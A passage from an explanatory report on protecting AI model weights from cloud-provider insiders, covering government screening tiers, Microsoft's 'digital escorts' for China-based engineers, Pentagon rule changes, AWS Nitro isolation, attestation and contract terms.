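- Administrators manage the software that divides servers among customers. Unless the design prevents it, they can read a server's memory while a model is running.
- Support engineers diagnose faults remotely, sometimes from other countries.
- Hardware technicians replace drives, chips and cables, and could attach a device to a server.
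- Guards and cleaners can enter server rooms or let someone else in.

Subcontractors may employ any of these people, so even the provider may know little about them.

### Screening in government clouds

The US government faced the same problem when it moved its data to commercial clouds. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has assessed the security of cloud services that companies want to sell to federal agencies. Providers must assign each job a risk level and screen the people who do it.

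The Defense Department adds stricter rules for more sensitive data. The table lists the main requirements as of January 2025, taken from the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide by DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency.

| Impact level | Data | Provider staff who may have access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public | Anyone | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | US citizens, nationals, permanent residents and protected refugees | Tier 2 |
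| 5 | Sensitive but unclassified, including national security systems | Same as level 4 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 for access to customers' data |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 if misconduct could do government-wide harm |

Tier 3 is the investigation for a Secret clearance, and Tier 5 is for Top Secret. The rules also cover people who never log in, such as janitors, who need a Tier 2 investigation or an escort to clean a server room at level 4 or 5. At levels 5 and 6, providers use equipment dedicated to government customers, so their other staff have no reason to touch it.

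A lab could ask a provider to sort jobs in the same way and to give it dedicated equipment. But it could not order the investigations, which are the responsibility of the government agency that buys the service. The lab could ask for staff who have already passed an investigation for government work, though it would not see their files and would compete with federal customers for their time.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

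In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems at levels 4 and 5. The department's rules barred foreign persons from those systems, so Microsoft had "digital escorts," Americans with clearances, enter the engineers' commands.

An engineer in China would file a request, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two then met on a video call, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort copied and pasted them into the government's system.

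Many escorts could not judge the commands they were pasting. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience. One staffing company advertised the job at $18 an hour. It required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea."

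About 50 escorts at that company handled hundreds of requests a month from China, or fewer than 20 each on average, so lack of time seems a less likely explanation than lack of knowledge. The government had cleared the escorts to handle secrets, but a clearance did not mean they could read code. They would not have qualified under the nuclear two-person rule, which requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect step. Federal guidance on maintenance work also called for technically qualified escorts.

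Microsoft chose this arrangement largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who discussed it with federal officials, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Crowley called escorts "the path of least resistance" and said that hiring citizens would have made the service too expensive for the government.

Microsoft said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained escorts to protect data and prevent harm. It said an employee in the United States also reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. A former vice president who helped develop the system said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer misused the arrangement, but escorts who could not recognize an attack could not have reported one.

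### What the Pentagon knew and how it responded

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan the company had submitted that February. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan described screened operators escorting "non-screened personnel," but did not mention China or foreign engineers. DISA accepted the plan.

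Kratos, an outside assessor, had also checked Microsoft's compliance, but Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, as the government's process requires. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that being paid by Microsoft influenced its work.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud soon after ProPublica's first story. ProPublica also found that the company had used similar escorts in a cloud for civilian agencies. It reported that in August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. By December, the Pentagon had not published results from the audit or the investigation, and it did not answer ProPublica's questions about them.

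In September 2025 the Pentagon limited escorted work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in those systems. ProPublica reported that providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the foreign worker, the worker's country, and the commands used.

Congress enacted a ban that December, but summaries differ on whom it covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even if an American supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under GovWin's description but not under Nextgov's.

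In June 2026 the Pentagon tightened its rules again. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a guide to the changes by the consulting firm InfusionPoints, everyone with electronic access at levels 4 to 6 now counts as an administrator and needs at least a Tier 3 investigation. Escorts are acceptable only for people without electronic access, such as cleaners. InfusionPoints supports the goal but wants the government to phase in the rules, because providers do not control the long waits for investigations.

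The government has also approved a Microsoft cloud product that its own experts could not vouch for. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes an internal report from late 2024 on the product, GCC High, which is for sensitive government data. After years of trying, Microsoft still had not fully explained, to the reviewers' satisfaction, how it protects data moving between servers. The reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture," but FedRAMP authorized the product anyway. An AI lab's engineers may understand cloud systems better than many agencies do, but the lab could face the same choice between accepting an incomplete answer and giving up the service.

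### Removing the administrator's access

Better screening achieves little when hundreds of people have access. Suppose 500 of a provider's staff could reach a lab's weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one was compromised would be more than 99%. If stricter screening halved each person's risk, the chance would still be 92%. If the provider instead redesigned its machines so that only 25 people could reach the weights, the chance would fall to 22% with no extra screening.

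AWS has sold servers designed this way since 2017, under the name Nitro. According to its documentation, nobody can log in to a Nitro host, the physical server that runs customers' virtual machines, or read those machines' memory. For maintenance, even the most privileged AWS administrators have to use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to a customer's data. This stops administrators and support engineers from browsing through a customer's files, and would have made escorts like Microsoft's largely unnecessary for protecting those files.

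AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design in late 2022, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). The reviewers found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims. But they reviewed only the architecture, so they could not establish that every server matches the design or that later versions are equally sound. NCC Group also wrote that a malicious attack would have a similar impact to a small hardware failure. That is reassuring for customers worried about outages, but not for those worried about theft, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights.

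Encrypted memory protects against someone who gets past the software protections. The processor encrypts data before storing it in memory, so a technician who copies the memory gets nothing readable. Large AI models run on many chips at once, so the links between chips need encryption too. The weights still have to be readable inside the chips during calculations.

The lab can also hold the encryption keys itself, so that a stolen drive or backup is useless without the lab's cooperation. According to the Pentagon's rules, customers who control their keys can also make data unreadable by deleting the key, without alerting the provider. A lab could do this when it leaves a provider. But a machine needs the key to run the model, so the lab has to know which machines it can trust with the key.

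Attestation lets a machine prove what software it is running. A typical system works like this:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognize the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to a server that the lab controls.
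4. The lab's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It sends the key to the weights only if both checks succeed.

If an administrator secretly installed altered software, the fingerprint would change and the machine would not receive the key. The lab can use the same method against its own insiders. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that customers can build to shut out their own administrators.

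### Physical attacks and the firmware team

These protections are weaker against someone who can handle the hardware. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the draft SL5 standard, warns that commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. It adds that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, instead of isolating their own memory. A technician with enough time alone might attach probes to a server or tamper with a chip. Cameras, locked racks and a second technician who understands the work therefore remain important even if no administrator can log in.

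The draft calls for AI chips that resist tampering and can deny access to the server around them. These features take years to develop, so labs have to ask chipmakers for them while the chips are still being designed. The draft also identifies a gap in the software that could let an attacker leak data by combining several operations that are each permitted.

The provider's firmware team is harder to guard against. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware, including the features that keep administrators out. If a firmware engineer added a backdoor and the provider released that version as genuine, attestation would not detect it, because the machine would be running the official software. A lab could demand to inspect the source code before approving each version, but a skilled engineer can make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake. The lab would also have to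 review urgent security fixes quickly.

AWS says it uses multi-person approval, logs that nobody can alter, and separation of duties, with different teams running access controls and monitoring. These measures make it harder for an engineer to act alone, but they do not protect a lab from a provider whose management decides to cooperate with a government or a rival. Google and Amazon also design some of their own AI chips, and a lab that rents those chips relies on the same company for the hardware, the firmware and the proof that both are genuine.

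### What a lab can put in a contract

Labs can use contracts to cover some of the people the technology does not exclude, but the terms have to be specific. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, described the escort affair as a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor." A lab that asks only whether staff with access have passed a background check could get a truthful answer that leaves out the unscreened engineers who tell those staff what to do.

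| Contract term | What the lab can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Screening level for each job, including subcontractors | Certificates and a sample of records, where privacy law allows | The quality of the checks, and whether the list of people is complete |
| Countries from which staff may work | Locations recorded in the logs | Who is actually at the keyboard or giving the instructions |
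| Notice and approval before anyone gets access | The requests it receives | Whether anyone can bypass the request system |
| Logs of each person's commands | Whether entries match the lab's own records | Whether the provider left anything out |
| Audits by an assessor the lab chooses and pays | Conditions during the visit | Conditions the rest of the time |
| Attestation and keys held by the lab | Each machine's software before it gets the key | The chipmaker and the people who write the firmware |

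Location is a better basis for restrictions than nationality. A Yale specialist on Chinese law told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. That pressure is most immediate for someone working in China. A lab that told its provider to exclude Chinese citizens in the United States could face the same discrimination claims it would face for excluding them from its own staff.

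Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year at the full rate, which should give Anthropic some power to insist on terms for screening staff. But either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and a lab that urgently needs computing power may not want to risk a dispute over background checks. Neither company appears to have published any such terms.

Renting from several providers makes a lab less dependent on any one of them, but every provider that holds a copy of the weights adds its staff to the people who could steal them, and a thief can target whichever provider is weakest. The SL5 draft would keep each isolated group of machines that handles weights in a single building and require encrypted drives for transfers too large for the group's slow outside connection. A lab that followed the draft would need a separately guarded site at each provider. The lab could reduce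 the risk of theft by keeping its most capable unreleased models with the provider whose controls it can check best and using the others for models whose theft would do less harm.
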